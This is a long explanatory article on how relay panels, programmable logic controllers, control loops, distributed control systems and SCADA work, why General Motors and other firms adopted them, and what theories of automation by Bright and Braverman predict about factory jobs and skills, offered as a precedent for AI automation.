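# Industrial controllers and SCADA as precedents for AI automation: what they did to factory jobs, skills and labour politics

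## How relay panels, PLCs, control rooms and SCADA work

Industrial control systems are the devices and software that run machinery without a person making each adjustment by hand. They start and stop motors in the right order, hold temperatures and pressures steady, and show operators the state of the plant. Factories, refineries, waterworks, railways and power grids depend on them. Since the late 1960s, programmable electronic controllers have taken over much of this work from cabinets of electrical switches and from people. Economists, sociologists and trade unions have argued ever since about how this affected factory jobs and skills, and the change is now one of the precedents for automation by artificial intelligence.

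There are two broad kinds of control. Sequential control puts actions in order. A lift, for example, must close its doors before it moves and stop level with the floor before it opens them (Walker's 2012 doctoral thesis, *The Programmable Logic Controller*). Continuous control holds a quantity near a chosen value while conditions change, as when a power station keeps its boiler pressure steady as demand for steam rises and falls. Many plants need both, such as a brewery that makes beer in bulk and then fills bottles one by one.

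### Relay panels

A relay is a switch worked by electricity. Current through a coil of wire turns it into a magnet, which moves a metal part that carries one or more electrical contacts. According to a textbook for technicians from NSCC, a Canadian college, a "normally open" contact closes when the coil has current, and a "normally closed" contact opens.

An electrician can build logic from a few relays. Two contacts in series pass current only if both are closed, which is AND. Two contacts in parallel pass current if either is closed, which is OR. A normally closed contact opens when its relay's coil is powered, which is NOT. A relay also acts as an amplifier, since a weak current in the coil can switch a strong one through the contacts.

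A relay panel is a cabinet of these switches whose wiring fixes the order in which a machine acts. A typical automated production line of the 1960s had one, and a large line could need a room of racks (Erickson, 1996, *Programmable logic controllers*). Such a room held hundreds or thousands of relays, according to GlobalSpec's *How the PLC Revolutionized Industrial Process Control*. Electricians built and repaired panels from a ladder diagram, a drawing with two vertical lines for the power supply and a horizontal rung between them for each circuit.

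Suppose a manager wants a conveyor to wait for one more sensor before it moves. An engineer redraws the affected rungs of the ladder diagram. An electrician then looks for a spare contact on the right relay and, if there is none, adds an auxiliary relay. Somebody stops the plant, the electrician moves the wires, and the two of them test the result. Alan Morris, an instrument engineer whom Walker interviewed, remembered the main difficulty as the time the plant stood idle during any change to the sequence. Tony Daley, an electrical engineer at a water authority in north-west England, remembered that every auxiliary relay was one more part that could fail, and that mistakes crept into the wiring diagrams as people modified the panels. Electricians could then be looking for faults with a diagram that no longer matched the wiring.

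Finding a fault was slow even with a correct drawing, because one bad contact among hundreds could stop a line and nothing on the panel showed which one it was. David Young, who spent four decades in the steel industry, called relays very reliable, but they did fail occasionally and needed a lot of maintenance.

### The programmable logic controller

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that does a relay panel's work in software, so changing the control logic means reprogramming rather than rewiring. Car plants installed the first ones in 1969. Erickson lists the main parts as a processor, a power supply, and input and output modules. The input modules are wired to push-buttons and sensors, and the output modules to lamps, valves and motor starters. The casing and circuits tolerate heat of about 70°C, damp, vibration and electrical noise. A technician writes the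 program on a separate device and loads it into the controller's memory.

The processor then repeats one cycle, the scan, for as long as the machine has power:

1. It reads every input and copies the values into memory.
2. It works through the program from top to bottom, using those copies, and stores the results.
3. It writes the results to the outputs, all together, and starts again.

Copying the sensor readings in the first step ensures that the whole program works from the same state of the machine. If the processor instead read each sensor whenever the program needed it, a sensor could change partway through the scan, and the top of the program would act on one state and the bottom on another. Erickson gives the length of a scan as 1 to 10 milliseconds; Walker, citing a textbook, gives 10 to 50. A PLC takes its circuits in turn, whereas those in a relay panel all act at once. The machine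 still behaves in much the same way, because a whole scan takes about as long as a relay needs to move, or less.

Most PLC programmers write in ladder logic, a notation that looks like the wiring diagrams electricians already used. Walker cites an estimate that 70 per cent of PLC programs in 2007 were in this form. The contacts and coils on the screen stand for bits in memory, but an electrician can read a rung as if current flowed through it.

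A motor with two push-buttons shows how a rung works. Both buttons spring back on release, so the motor has to keep running after the operator's finger leaves Start. One rung is enough:

**Motor = (Start OR Motor) AND NOT Stop**

The "Motor" on the right-hand side is the value the previous scan left in memory. A press of a fifth of a second lasts for twenty 10-millisecond scans, so the table below shows only the scans where something changes.

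| What the operator is doing | Start | Stop | Motor, from the last scan | Result of this scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | off | off | off | off |
| Pressing Start | on | off | off | on |
| Still pressing Start | on | off | on | on |
| Letting go of Start | off | off | on | on |
| Pressing Stop | off | on | on | off |
| Letting go of Stop | off | off | off | off |

When the operator releases Start, the rung stays true because the motor was already on. Engineers call this a latch or seal circuit. Pressing Stop breaks the latch, and releasing Stop does not restore it, because by then neither Start nor Motor is on. If somebody presses both buttons together, NOT Stop is false and the motor stays off.

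Electricians wire the physical Stop button so that current flows through it to the PLC until someone presses it. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so it stops the motor just as a press does. A broken wire on the Start button only prevents a start. Because the Stop input is on when the button is at rest, the programmer draws its contact as normally open and does not need to invert the signal. Erickson notes that this regularly causes confusion.

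Suppose the firm decides the motor may run only with a safety guard in place. The rule becomes Motor = (Start OR Motor) AND NOT Stop AND Guard. On a relay panel, this change means revising the drawing, finding spare contacts and moving wires. With a PLC, an electrician runs one wire from a switch on the guard to an input module, and someone adds one contact to the rung. If the guard switch is already wired to an input for another rung, only the program changes. Other electrical work stays the same. A PLC's output is generally too weak to drive a large motor, so it operates a relay or a motor starter, which electricians still install and repair.

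Timers and counters extend the same method to long sequences. Walker gives a five-rung program for a heated mixing vessel. When an operator presses Fill, the pump runs until the liquid reaches an upper level switch. The stirrer and heater then start. Once the liquid is hot, a timer begins, and when the time is up the drain valve opens. The operator presses one button per batch instead of working half a dozen switches while watching a gauge, a thermometer and a clock.

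### Control loops

A thermostat switches the heater in that vessel on or off. Many processes need finer control, so engineers use a control loop, in which a sensor, a controller and a valve or motor together hold a quantity such as temperature at a chosen value, the setpoint. The sensor measures the quantity, the controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, and the valve or motor makes the correction, which the sensor then measures. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, calls this a closed loop. It contrasts this with an open loop, which applies fixed settings whatever the result, and with manual mode, in which people do all the controlling.

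The most common way to calculate the correction combines proportional, integral and derivative action, or PID. A tank that feeds a production line can illustrate what each does. The setpoint is a water level of 200 centimetres. With the inlet valve half open, water enters as fast as the line draws it off, so the level stays constant. If the line then draws a fifth more, the valve would have to be 60 per cent open to match it.

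Proportional action moves the valve in proportion to the error, the gap between the setpoint and the measured level. If each centimetre of shortfall opens the valve by one more percentage point, the valve opens as the level sinks until, at a shortfall of ten centimetres, it is 60 per cent open and the flows balance again. The level then stays at 190. Proportional action alone cannot bring it back to 200, because with no shortfall the valve would return to half open and the level would fall again.

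Integral action adds up the error over time and keeps opening the valve while any shortfall remains. This brings the level back to 200 and holds the valve at 60 per cent with no error left. Derivative action responds to how fast the error is changing. It opens the valve further when the level is falling quickly, before much of a shortfall has built up, and closes it slightly when the level is rising quickly back towards 200, so that the water does not overshoot.

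Someone has to set the strength of each action, which engineers call tuning. If the actions are too strong, the valve and the level oscillate. If they are too weak, the level drifts after every disturbance and takes a long time to return. One loop can also control another. In a heated tank, the temperature loop may adjust the setpoint of a second loop that regulates steam flow, so the operator chooses only the temperature.

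Automatic regulation does not require a digital computer. Engineers told Walker that chemical plants in the early 1970s ran separate controllers for their loops, some of which worked by compressed air. Operators in those plants had already stopped turning many of the valves by hand before the control-room computers arrived, so that change in their work should not be attributed to the computers.

### The control room

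A distributed control system (DCS) is a network of controllers that runs the control loops of one plant, which can number in the hundreds at a refinery or chemical works. Operators watch the system from a control room. Each controller sits near the equipment and runs a share of the loops, so if one fails, the others keep running. A supervisory computer sends setpoints to the controllers and collects readings from them, and a database called a historian stores the readings for later study. David Leeming, who maintained agrochemical plants in England, told Walker that the large computer-controlled plants had 1,200 or more inputs and outputs. In chemical works, most of these were measured quantities such as temperatures and pressures rather than on-off signals.

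Before screens, many control rooms had a mimic panel, a wall diagram of the plant with real lamps and switches wired into it. A DCS shows the same diagram on screens, along with trends, alarms and past values. To make a vessel five degrees hotter, an operator types in a new setpoint. The supervisory computer passes it to the local controller, which moves the steam valve. The operator can also switch a loop to manual and set the valve directly. Engineers use the same network to change the tuning or the control program itself.

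When equipment fails, operators take over some or all of the work of the controllers. NIST advises designers to let a plant step down in stages, from normal operation under full automation, to emergency operation with less automation and more work for operators, to manual operation with no automation. Operators therefore need to be able to do the controllers' work by hand.

### SCADA

A DCS serves one site. The equipment of pipelines, water networks, railways and power grids is spread over a whole region, so their owners watch and operate it through software and communication links known as supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA).

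A water company might have forty pumping stations, each with a PLC or a remote terminal unit, a small controller with a radio, telephone, cable or satellite link. The controller starts and stops the pumps according to the level in the local tank. A server at the control centre polls the stations, contacting them at set intervals, such as NIST's examples of 5 and 60 seconds, to collect their readings. The server stores the readings, checks them against limits programmed by an engineer, and updates the operators' screens. If an operator wants a fuller tank before the morning peak, the server sends the station a new setpoint and the local controller runs the pumps to reach it. A station can send an urgent alarm without waiting for the next poll.

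If a SCADA system polls its sites once a minute, the data on the operator's screen can be a minute old. Designers therefore leave fast reactions to the local controllers, many of which can act without instructions from the centre. The centre can also issue commands automatically. In NIST's railway example, the SCADA system stops a train before it enters a flooded section of track. The communication links are a weak point. NIST describes how the failure of a microwave network behind a power grid's SCADA system could lead to the loss of a large generating unit and then blackouts over a wide area.

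The names overlap. A power station's DCS exchanges data with the grid's SCADA, and PLCs serve as local controllers in both. Factory engineers also use "SCADA" for the personal-computer screens used to supervise a group of PLCs in a single works, as Young did when he described the steel industry to Walker.

### The work around the equipment

Daley recalled that automation, especially SCADA and distributed control, reduced the number of people his water company needed to run its plant, though Walker's account of the interview gives no figure. The same systems logged every change to the plant and who made it, and Daley said these logs ended unauthorised alterations.

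Programming was new work, and firms could assign it to different people. Ladder logic made it accessible to electricians. Peter Bruce, who designed controls for wire-drawing machines, taught himself PLCs with hardly any formal training, and found ladder diagrams the easiest thing to explain to a customer's maintenance staff. John Pittwood, another of Walker's engineers, remembered that people at first called PLCs "configurable" rather than "programmable" to make them more acceptable on the shop floor. In chemical plants, where measured quantities mattered more than switching, process and instrument engineers did more of the control design.

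Repair changed as well. Erickson points to input and output modules that diagnose their own faults and plug in and out, which spares electricians much of the wire tracing. Early programming devices helped less. Young described one the size of a suitcase that displayed a single rung at a time, so technicians searched reams of printout for faults. Programs also brought back some of the old trouble with drawings. Pittwood found that engineers altered programs on the spot, wrote little down, and often kept personal copies that differed from one another.

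These accounts come from the memories of senior engineers, and Walker's interviews include no machine operators and no electricians who stayed in hands-on work. They are good evidence of what the tasks were, but weaker evidence of how often each person did them. The table below combines them with NIST's description of the equipment. It lists tasks rather than jobs because the same electrician might lose the rewiring and gain the programming. "Moved" means a person still does the task in another place or with other tools.

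| Task | With relay panels and hand control | What a PLC changed | What a DCS changed | What SCADA changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Electricians wire the logic, the sensors and the motors | **Removed:** rewiring to alter the logic. **Unchanged:** wiring of sensors and motors | **Removed:** many separate cables. **Created:** installing the plant network | **Created:** installing radio, telephone or cable links to each station |
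| Setting up | Operators and technicians adjust timers, valves and single controllers on the spot | **Moved:** timings and batch recipes, into the program | **Moved:** setpoints and tuning, to screens | **Moved:** setpoints of remote stations, to the control centre |
| Operating | Operators switch each step by hand, or start a sequence that a relay panel runs | **Removed:** hand switching between steps, where no relay panel had done so already | **Moved:** setpoint changes and manual control of valves, to the control room | **Removed:** much routine switching on site. **Moved:** the remaining commands, to the control centre |
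| Watching | Operators read gauges and lamps near the equipment or on a mimic panel | **Unchanged,** unless the plant adds screens | **Moved:** reading of gauges, to screens. **Created:** handling alarms from the whole plant | **Moved:** watching of remote sites, to the control centre. **Created:** watching the links |
| Repairing | Electricians trace faults through relays and wires | **Removed:** most relay repairs. **Moved:** tracing of logic faults, to the programming device. **Created:** swapping modules | **Created:** upkeep of networks and servers. **Unchanged:** repair of valves and pumps | **Moved:** much first diagnosis, off site. **Unchanged:** the trip to replace a broken part |
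| Programming | None: engineers draw circuits and electricians wire them | **Created:** writing, testing and storing ladder programs | **Created:** configuring loops, displays and alarms | **Created:** configuring polling, limits and automatic responses |

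## Why firms adopted controllers: the record left by engineers and companies

General Motors was the first big customer for programmable logic controllers (PLCs). In the late 1960s its Hydra-matic division in Ypsilanti, Michigan, made about two million automatic transmissions a year on transfer lines, long rows of machines that passed each part from one to the next. Ball (2015), in *The Dawn of the Programmable Logic Controller (PLC)*, describes one line that turned rough castings into transmission cases. It was 420 feet long, with 58 work stations and 329 cutting tools. Most machines on such lines had their own cabinet of relays. The cabinets ran hot, contacts bounced and short circuits caused serious disruption. By one estimate, a stopped line cost $1,600 a minute in 1965 dollars.

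Hydra-matic's engineers installed three computers between 1965 and 1969, two to monitor test stands and an assembly line and one to control a machine that assembled clutches. Managers justified the expense by citing fewer rejects, less scrap and quicker troubleshooting. But relay panels still controlled the transfer lines, and in April 1968 Dave Emmett, who ran the division's Circuitry Group, proposed replacing the panels with a "standard machine controller". According to a trade article that NSCC reprints, Emmett wanted lower maintenance costs, better diagnosis of faults and smaller panels. Randy Brodzik, who later worked for Emmett, remembered that Emmett also wanted to be able to change a machine's sequence without spending hours on new drawings and wiring.

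Bill Stone, a supervisor in the division, presented the idea at a machine-tool forum in May, and in June the division sent suppliers a request with just four pages of design specifications. Ball lists the main ones there and in an earlier article, Control Engineering's *How Programmable Logic Controllers Emerged from Industry Needs*. The controller had to:

- consist of modules, and work on the factory floor close to high voltages and vibration
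- be easy to program and reprogram
- start with 32 inputs and 16 outputs, with room to grow to 256 and 128
- accept 120-volt signals and supply at least sixteen 120-volt outputs of 4 amps each
- run eight timers at once, adjustable from 0.1 to 10 seconds
- keep its program through a power failure of up to 12 hours
- show the state of its input and output signals
- have 1K of memory (about a thousand words), expandable to 4K

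These are the needs of people who look after machines. The list does not include how many workers the firm hoped to employ at the plant, but a firm would not put that in a technical request to suppliers.

### Several firms with the same idea

Bedford Associates, a small engineering firm in Massachusetts, arrived at a similar design while working on a different problem. Its engineers fitted minicomputers to machine tools, and each job took about six months of programming and debugging. Dick Morley, a co-founder, described a reusable controller in a twelve-page memo dated 1 January 1968. According to Ball, Bedford had a prototype running in March and showed it to Landis, a machine-tool builder, in April, a month before Stone's talk.

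Struthers-Dunn, a relay manufacturer, had started even earlier. In 1967 it hired an engineer, Pete Bartlett, who began developing an "industrial logic computer". The parent company of Bartlett's former employer sued over trade secrets, and the lawsuit halted the work for about a year. Struthers-Dunn's controller, the VIP, first ran in a Ford stamping plant in 1971.

Ball attributes the coincidence to the rapid progress of solid-state electronics in the 1960s, which gave all these engineers the same parts at about the same time. They also had customers or colleagues with the same complaints about relays. If any one of them had not worked on the problem, the PLC would probably still have arrived within a year or two.

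Seven companies obtained GM's specification, and three delivered a controller. They were Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a leading maker of minicomputers; Information Instruments (3-I), a long-standing Hydra-matic contractor; and Bedford, which had by then set up a separate manufacturer, Modicon.

| Controller | First use at Hydra-matic | How users changed the program | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
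| DEC PDP-14 | June 1969, on a gear grinder | They wrote Boolean equations on punched tape, and DEC made a new memory board in about a week | Hydra-matic replaced it in 1971 |
| 3-I PDQ-II | Summer 1969, on part of an assembly machine | They wrote Boolean equations and punched a tape with the help of a minicomputer | Hydra-matic replaced it in 1971 |
| Modicon 084 | November 1969, on a gear grinder | They keyed in a ladder diagram on a plug-in panel | It ran for more than ten years |

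The memo, the first prototype and the specification therefore date from 1968, and the first PLCs at work in a factory from 1969. DEC's *DIGITAL Computing Timeline* puts the PDP-14's delivery in March 1969, three months earlier than Ball's account does. A company photograph, DEC's *PDP-14 before shipment to IEEE* (1969), is dated 21 March. IEEE is a society of electrical engineers, so the March delivery may have been to an exhibition.

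The participants disagree more sharply about whether Modicon was answering GM's request. Ball writes that Bedford's sales manager, Lee Rosseau, attended Stone's talk and muttered that Bedford already had such a machine. Morley wrote in Manufacturing AUTOMATION's *The PLC adventure Part 2* that the team built its controller without knowing of a GM specification, and Dunn (2009), in *The father of invention*, gives much the same version. Both accounts could be true if they describe different machines. The prototype of March 1968 came before the specification. The 084 reached GM eighteen months after Rosseau heard Stone speak, and someone at Bedford had very likely read the specification by then.

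Morley's recollections are lively but not very reliable on dates. In *The PLC adventure Part 1*, Morley (2006) puts the start of the team's work in the autumn of 1968, half a year after Ball's prototype. In Manufacturing AUTOMATION's *Christening the controller*, he describes a visit to Landis by DEC's president, Ken Olsen. A Landis engineer poured Coke over a running 084 and offered to buy PDP-14s once they could survive the same treatment. Morley says Olsen "soon cancelled" the product, but DEC was still printing PDP-14 brochures in 1972. In *Memories from John Beattie*, Beattie, a GM engineer who finished university that year, recalls proposing a PDP-14 for four lines that made foam seat pads.

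The patents do not settle who came first either. Control Engineering says Morley's patent predates all others for PLCs, but another Modicon patent, Fletcher and Rosseau's *Digital computer-industrial controller system and apparatus* (1972), has a lower number. American patents are numbered in order of grant, so Morley's was granted later. Morley himself declined the title of inventor and joked to Dunn that fifty people had each invented half of the PLC.

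### Why ladder logic won

GM's engineers disagreed about who should be able to program the new controller. Emmett's Circuitry Group wanted to keep the ladder diagrams it already used. The division's Computer Group favoured the PDQ-II, which had performed well on the clutch line and could handle complex Boolean equations (expressions built from AND, OR and NOT). Douglas Brant, who worked on equipment specifications there, thought the rivalry was about "people's territory". Programs written as equations belonged to the computer engineers, whereas circuit designers and electricians could keep control of programs drawn as ladder diagrams.

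Bedford chose ladder logic after demonstrating to machine builders in 1968, partly on the builders' advice. Fletcher and Rosseau describe how a user entered a program by turning one set of thumbwheels to the number of a rung, selecting a normally open or normally closed contact, and turning another set to the number of the relay that would operate it. The user then used two buttons to place the contact in one of four positions on the rung. The designers knowingly gave up computing speed to make programming this simple. According to NSCC, the wheels were stiff enough to leave calluses, but users did not have to learn a computer language.

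DEC stored the PDP-14's program in a braid of wires because electrical noise could not corrupt it, but this meant that a plant could not change the program by itself. By 1972 DEC was also selling a rewritable memory (DEC, *PDP 14 Product Summary*, 1972) and advertising software it had written that accepted ladder diagrams (DEC, *Control Relay Translator*, 1972). Customers still needed a PDP-8 minicomputer to run that software, and Hydra-matic had by then removed its PDP-14.

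GM's staff and Ball both explained the outcome mainly by the fact that ordinary plant engineers and electricians could work with the 084. The 084 was also the only one of the three machines in a hardened case, so the contest did not test programming languages alone. But reliability alone does not explain the outcome either. Stone reported in 1970 that the new controllers had cut failures by about two-thirds, and his figures came almost entirely from the PDP-14, which the plant then threw out.

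The German company Siemens brought out its first programmable PLC in 1973 with a text language called Statement List, and it sold very well. A Siemens author quoted by NSCC attributes this success to high standards of education in Germany, and the American preference for ladder diagrams to less intensive training of skilled workers. A German company has reason to favour this explanation, and Siemens later added ladder logic too. Still, the early sales show that a PLC could succeed without ladder logic where customers had staff who could use another language.

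Morley wrote in 2006 that "my target user was the electrician", and told Harrold, in *PLC Programming*, that plant electricians and instrument technicians relied on ladder diagrams for nearly all their troubleshooting. Documents from the time put more emphasis on engineers. Fletcher and Rosseau, Modicon's first president and its sales manager, wrote in 1969 of an "ordinary industrial engineer" with no programming experience. They described electricians as an expense of the old method, which required costly hand wiring. DEC also said its product was designed for control engineers, and expected the maintenance mechanic to repair it.

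Electricians could follow a program and find a fault in it when it was written in ladder logic, but not when it was written as Boolean equations on punched tape. Managers could decide whether electricians also wrote programs, because they controlled who was allowed to use the programming panel.

The early PLC most plainly bypassed computer specialists. Morley recalled that Modicon went around its customers' software departments and straight to the plant, and that the resentment this caused almost killed the company. Its sales staff came mostly from the trades and firms that used controllers. They also avoided the word "computer", because plant managers in the 1960s associated computers with installations that cost $200,000 or more and gave endless trouble. Morley wiped the blackboard whenever a colleague wrote the word on it.

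### Process computers, distributed control and SCADA

The computers in refineries and chemical works have a separate origin. Firms began buying them a decade before the PLC, to run continuous processes closer to their limits. Westinghouse Engineer (1961), an equipment maker's journal, listed three functions for a control computer: recording, supervising and controlling. A cautious buyer could use one to record without controlling, and several early installations in oil and chemicals only logged data.

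Laspe's 1963 paper *On Stream Computers* cites trade surveys that counted 63 process-control computers in September 1961 and 159 sales by May 1962, 43 of them in chemicals and petroleum. Laspe worked for a company that made such computers, and the paper's main example is one at a Monsanto ammonia plant in Luling, Louisiana. Large engine-driven compressors limited the plant's output, and their capacity varied with the weather. Operators corrected for this by changing the flow of gas a few times a shift. The computer recalculated the best flow every eight minutes and adjusted the controllers to match. Two engineers whom Laspe quotes said it also held the gas composition steadier than "even the best operator" could.

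Monsanto's eleven criteria for justifying the system included maximum gas flow, the right ratio of hydrogen to nitrogen, a log of important variables, and safe behaviour if the computer failed. None concerned the number of operators. One required the computer to send the operator a message when something was abnormal, so Monsanto evidently meant to keep somebody in the control room. The operator did lose the work of judging how hard to run the plant, probably the most skilled part of the job, but the justification did not mention this.

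Fletcher and Rosseau were much more critical of these machines. They wrote in 1969 that the promise of computer control had gone largely unfulfilled, because programming was "a nearly Herculean task" and every change in the process meant redoing much of it. They were selling the alternative, just as Laspe was selling the computers. The two accounts are compatible given the difference in scale between the plants. An ammonia works that ran without a break for months could recover a large programming bill through slightly higher output, but a gear grinder could not.

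A central computer was also a single point of failure. Hydra-matic had this problem in its plant, where a whole test line depended on one IBM machine. In 1975 Honeywell introduced the TDC 2000 and Yokogawa the CENTUM, distributed control systems that spread the control loops over many small microprocessor-based units. PLC makers were starting to pursue the same customers. NSCC dates the first PLCs with PID control to 1975, and Control Engineering counts Yokogawa among seven Japanese manufacturers that offered PLCs by then.

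SCADA has older roots, since electricity companies monitored and switched unattended substations over telephone lines long before they had digital computers. In the 1960s, power and pipeline companies began to install computers at their control centres. They wanted remote control because the equipment was far away, and somebody otherwise had to live near it or drive to it. Modicon's founders had a similar aim. Fletcher and Rosseau provided for a telephone link through which a central station could diagnose a customer's controller, correct its program and print it out. They wrote that on-site visits by skilled engineers had made computer control prohibitively expensive for many users. They explicitly wanted to save labour, but it was the labour of the supplier's specialists.

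### A common standard and controllers in software

Every PLC manufacturer developed its own version of ladder logic, and some added other languages, so a technician who knew one make had to learn the next. ProcessOnline's *The future PLC* dates the first formal programming standard to the early 1990s. That standard, IEC 61131-3, was published in 1993 and covers ladder diagrams, function blocks, two text languages and a chart notation for sequences. It did not make programs fully interchangeable. Selmo, a software vendor, complains in its web page *1968* that manufacturers' dialects survived and that programs are often so poorly documented that people have to phone whoever wrote them. A later standard for distributed control, IEC 61499, has had less success, which Rzonca, in *Developing a multiplatform control environment*, blames on weak support in the common programming tools.

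By then some suppliers were moving control off dedicated hardware. The German manufacturer Beckhoff delivered its first PC-based controller in 1986, for a double mitre saw. In its fortieth-anniversary account of this approach, Beckhoff (2026) describes the PLCs of the 1980s as reliable but inflexible, expensive and short of computing power. PLC makers had made the first two complaints about relay panels and minicomputers fifteen years before Beckhoff's 1986 controller.

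Engineers call a PLC program that runs on an ordinary industrial computer a soft PLC. The latest version is the virtual controller, which shares a server with other software and needs no box of its own in the cabinet. CODESYS sells virtual controllers, and its *Virtual Control* presents them as the next evolutionary stage. Control on a server gives a role in running machines to a plant's IT staff, roughly the people Morley's salesmen deliberately avoided.

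### Weighing the motives

Reducing downtime is the reason for adoption with the best evidence. Stone's 1970 figures compare relay panels with the new controller for every 100 machine inputs. Failures fell from 26 a month to a projected 8, and electrical maintenance from about 26 hours a month to 13. The sample was tiny and Stone had championed the project, but the figures were recorded at the time, not recalled later. A rough calculation shows why they would have persuaded a manager. Control Engineering gives early PLC prices of $3,500 to $7,000. With downtime costing $1,600 a minute, a controller at those prices paid for itself by preventing two to five minutes of it. NSCC gives a much higher price for some complete systems, $50,000 or more, but even $50,000 equals the cost of only about half an hour of downtime.

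Labour savings look small by comparison. Even if an electrician cost $10 an hour, more than car plants paid at the time, saving thirteen hours a month per 100 inputs would be worth $130, which is what a stopped line cost in five seconds. Hydra-matic had good reason to want fewer maintenance hours, but it would have bought the controllers without that saving.

Replacing relay panels with PLCs also saved little on machine operators, because the panels already ran the transfer lines automatically and the operators' jobs stayed much the same. It is plausible, then, that GM's records don't mention operators because saving on their labour was not a motive. A firm that used a PLC to automate manual work would have weighed the savings differently, but this record includes no such firms.

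Textbooks usually give model changeovers as the reason firms adopted controllers. According to a passage quoted by NSCC, car plants closed for two to three months every year to prepare for new models, with heavy losses of production. Rewiring can only have accounted for part of that time, since the plants also had to change tools and machinery. Morley's claim that PLCs cut six months of work to six days also needs caution. The six months was the time it took to program a minicomputer for a machine tool, so the claim is not evidence of how long electricians took to rewire a relay panel.

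Better documentation was a real motive for adopting controllers, and Fletcher and Rosseau argued for it at length. They blamed undocumented changes to relay panels for erratic behaviour and major breakdowns. The 084 could help because Modicon could print its program exactly as it stood in memory. But a printout showed only the program's logic, not the reasons for it, and ProcessOnline describes the documentation of early PLC programs as very poor or non-existent.

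Quality mattered most as a motive in the process industries, as at Monsanto, and for the computers that Hydra-matic used for testing. Engineers and firms rarely cited it as a reason for replacing relays.

Morley later told Marshall (2003) that jobs had left the United States and manufacturers had to automate to survive: "Automation did not push the jobs out. The jobs pulled in automation." Morley gave no figures for this and, as the inventor of an automation device, had an interest in believing it. The explanation does not fit the first sales, because GM bought its controllers to keep busy lines in Michigan running. It may hold for the New England machine-tool builders who were Bedford's early clients, since foreign competition did trouble them.

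Almost all of this evidence comes from engineers and sellers, mostly those whose products succeeded. They were well placed to know why a controller was better than a relay, but less likely to know what the finance department had assumed about staffing. A salesman in a unionised car plant would also have had good reason not to advertise that controllers could reduce the need for electricians.

Even a complete record of motives would not be enough to determine the effect on jobs. At Stone's rates, a plant that kept the same number of inputs would need half as many hours of electrical maintenance, while one that doubled its inputs because control had become so cheap would need as many hours as before.

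## What theories of automation predict for jobs and skills

Several theories of automation can be used to predict how many electricians a plant would employ and how much they would need to know, which Stone's figures for electrical repair at Hydra-matic do not show. Most of the theories were developed with machines other than PLCs in mind, and some predate the PLC, so their implications for a plant that installs one have to be inferred.

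Writers on skill use three terms for the possible outcomes. Deskilling is a fall in the knowledge and discretion a job requires, and upgrading is a rise. Polarisation is upgrading for some groups of workers and deskilling or job loss for others.

### Bright's hump

In the early 1960s American officials expected automation to shift employment toward more skilled jobs. Wolfbein (1962), who ran the Labor Department's new Office of Automation and Manpower, wrote that automation appeared to have sped up the growth of higher-skilled, white-collar and service work during the 1950s. Unemployment had become concentrated among unskilled and semi-skilled workers.

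James Bright of the Harvard Business School had already reached a different conclusion about work inside automated factories. His *Automation and Management* (1958) studied thirteen of the most advanced production systems of the mid-1950s, including an engine plant, a bakery, an oil refinery and a coal mine. Bright sorted machinery into seventeen levels and rated what each level required of the operator. Braverman reproduced Bright's main charts in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) and relied on them heavily.

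| Levels | Who or what controls the work | Skill the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | The worker, with bare hands, hand tools or powered tools | Rises |
| 5 to 8 | The mechanism, though the worker still directs it | Rises in some respects, falls overall |
| 9 to 11 | The mechanism, which also signals what it needs | Falls in most respects |
| 12 to 17 | The machine, which adjusts its own action | Falls to little or nothing |

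Bright illustrated this with a metalworker, who needs dexterity to work with a file. With a power tool, the metalworker also has to set and steer a machine, and becomes a machinist. Once the mechanism guides the cutting tool, the firm can often replace the machinist with a machine operator. At the highest levels of mechanization, the operator mostly patrols and watches. Bright called this rise and fall a hump in skill requirements.

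A PLC that replaces a relay panel barely moves a machine along Bright's scale of mechanization, so his theory implies little change for the machine's operators. The large drop in the skill they need would come when a controller takes over a machine that someone had been guiding by hand, or a control loop takes over a valve.

Automation's effects on repair work were less consistent. Bright found that many electricians needed extensive extra training. But in one plant with 700 maintenance workers, 80 of them electricians, its engineer needed only three or four people per shift who could repair electronics. Automation could also reduce repair work by making a production line more compact. Maintenance workers made up 21 per cent of the workforce at the most automatic small refinery in the country, compared with 50 to 60 per cent at conventional refineries.

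Bright offered the curve only as a suggested average, and drew it from his own ratings of a few plants. By 1963 other researchers had attached conditions to it. Unterberger, in *Automation and Job Evaluation Techniques*, described a rough consensus that skill and responsibility rise if workers have to step in when something goes wrong, and fall if the equipment corrects itself or shuts off. Skill needs also rise while a firm is getting new equipment to work and fall once it runs smoothly. A researcher who visits in the first few months may therefore find a rise in skill needs that does not last.

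Unterberger, who arbitrated pay disputes, had seen one such change at a pulp mill. An operator had bleached pulp at two machines, where he tested the mixture, adjusted the water and added chemicals, amid fumes that sometimes drove him out. The mill later moved him to an air-conditioned room full of dials, where he watched all six machines. He could slow or stop the process from there, but the company did not allow him to leave the room to fix problems himself. The union wanted the job to receive more grading points for his greater responsibility, while the company argued that its grading manual required fewer. Neither side pressed the case to a ruling.

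They disagreed partly about what to count. Most grading schemes gave skill at least half the points, but the basic steel industry's scheme gave skill less than a quarter and responsibility more than half. Unterberger thought the mill now paid its operator mainly for attentiveness, for which its manual gave no points. One scheme could therefore rate the new job below the old one while another rated it above.

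### Braverman: planning separated from doing

Harry Braverman, an American Marxist, accepted Bright's findings but explained them differently. He argued that managers choose and design machines to control how people work and to pay less for labour.

The argument begins with Frederick Taylor, the engineer who developed scientific management from the 1880s onwards. Taylor spent twenty-six years on metal-cutting experiments so that managers would know more than machinists did about speeds, tools and depths of cut. Managers could then plan the work in an office and hand out instructions. This saves money even if nobody works any faster because, as the mathematician Charles Babbage explained in 1832, a firm that splits a craft into parts has to pay craft wages only for the parts that need craft skill.

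Braverman's main modern example was numerical control (NC), in which coded instructions replace a machinist's hand movements in running a machine tool. The historian David Noble later developed the same argument. Braverman accepted that a machinist could do the whole job, including programming, and already knew most of what it required. Firms nevertheless split it among a programmer at a desk, a clerk who punched the tape and an operator who minded the machine. According to one reply to a University of Michigan survey, training an operator for conventional machines cost about twelve times as much as training one for NC. That figure leaves out the programmers, whose work Braverman expected to pass from former machinists to cheaper graduates of two-year colleges.

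This reasoning predicts that managers will give PLC programming to office staff, even though electricians could do it using ladder logic. Electricians would keep the repair work, but it would also become simpler. Braverman noted that firms replace whole modules to reduce downtime, so fewer mechanics need to know how to repair the parts inside.

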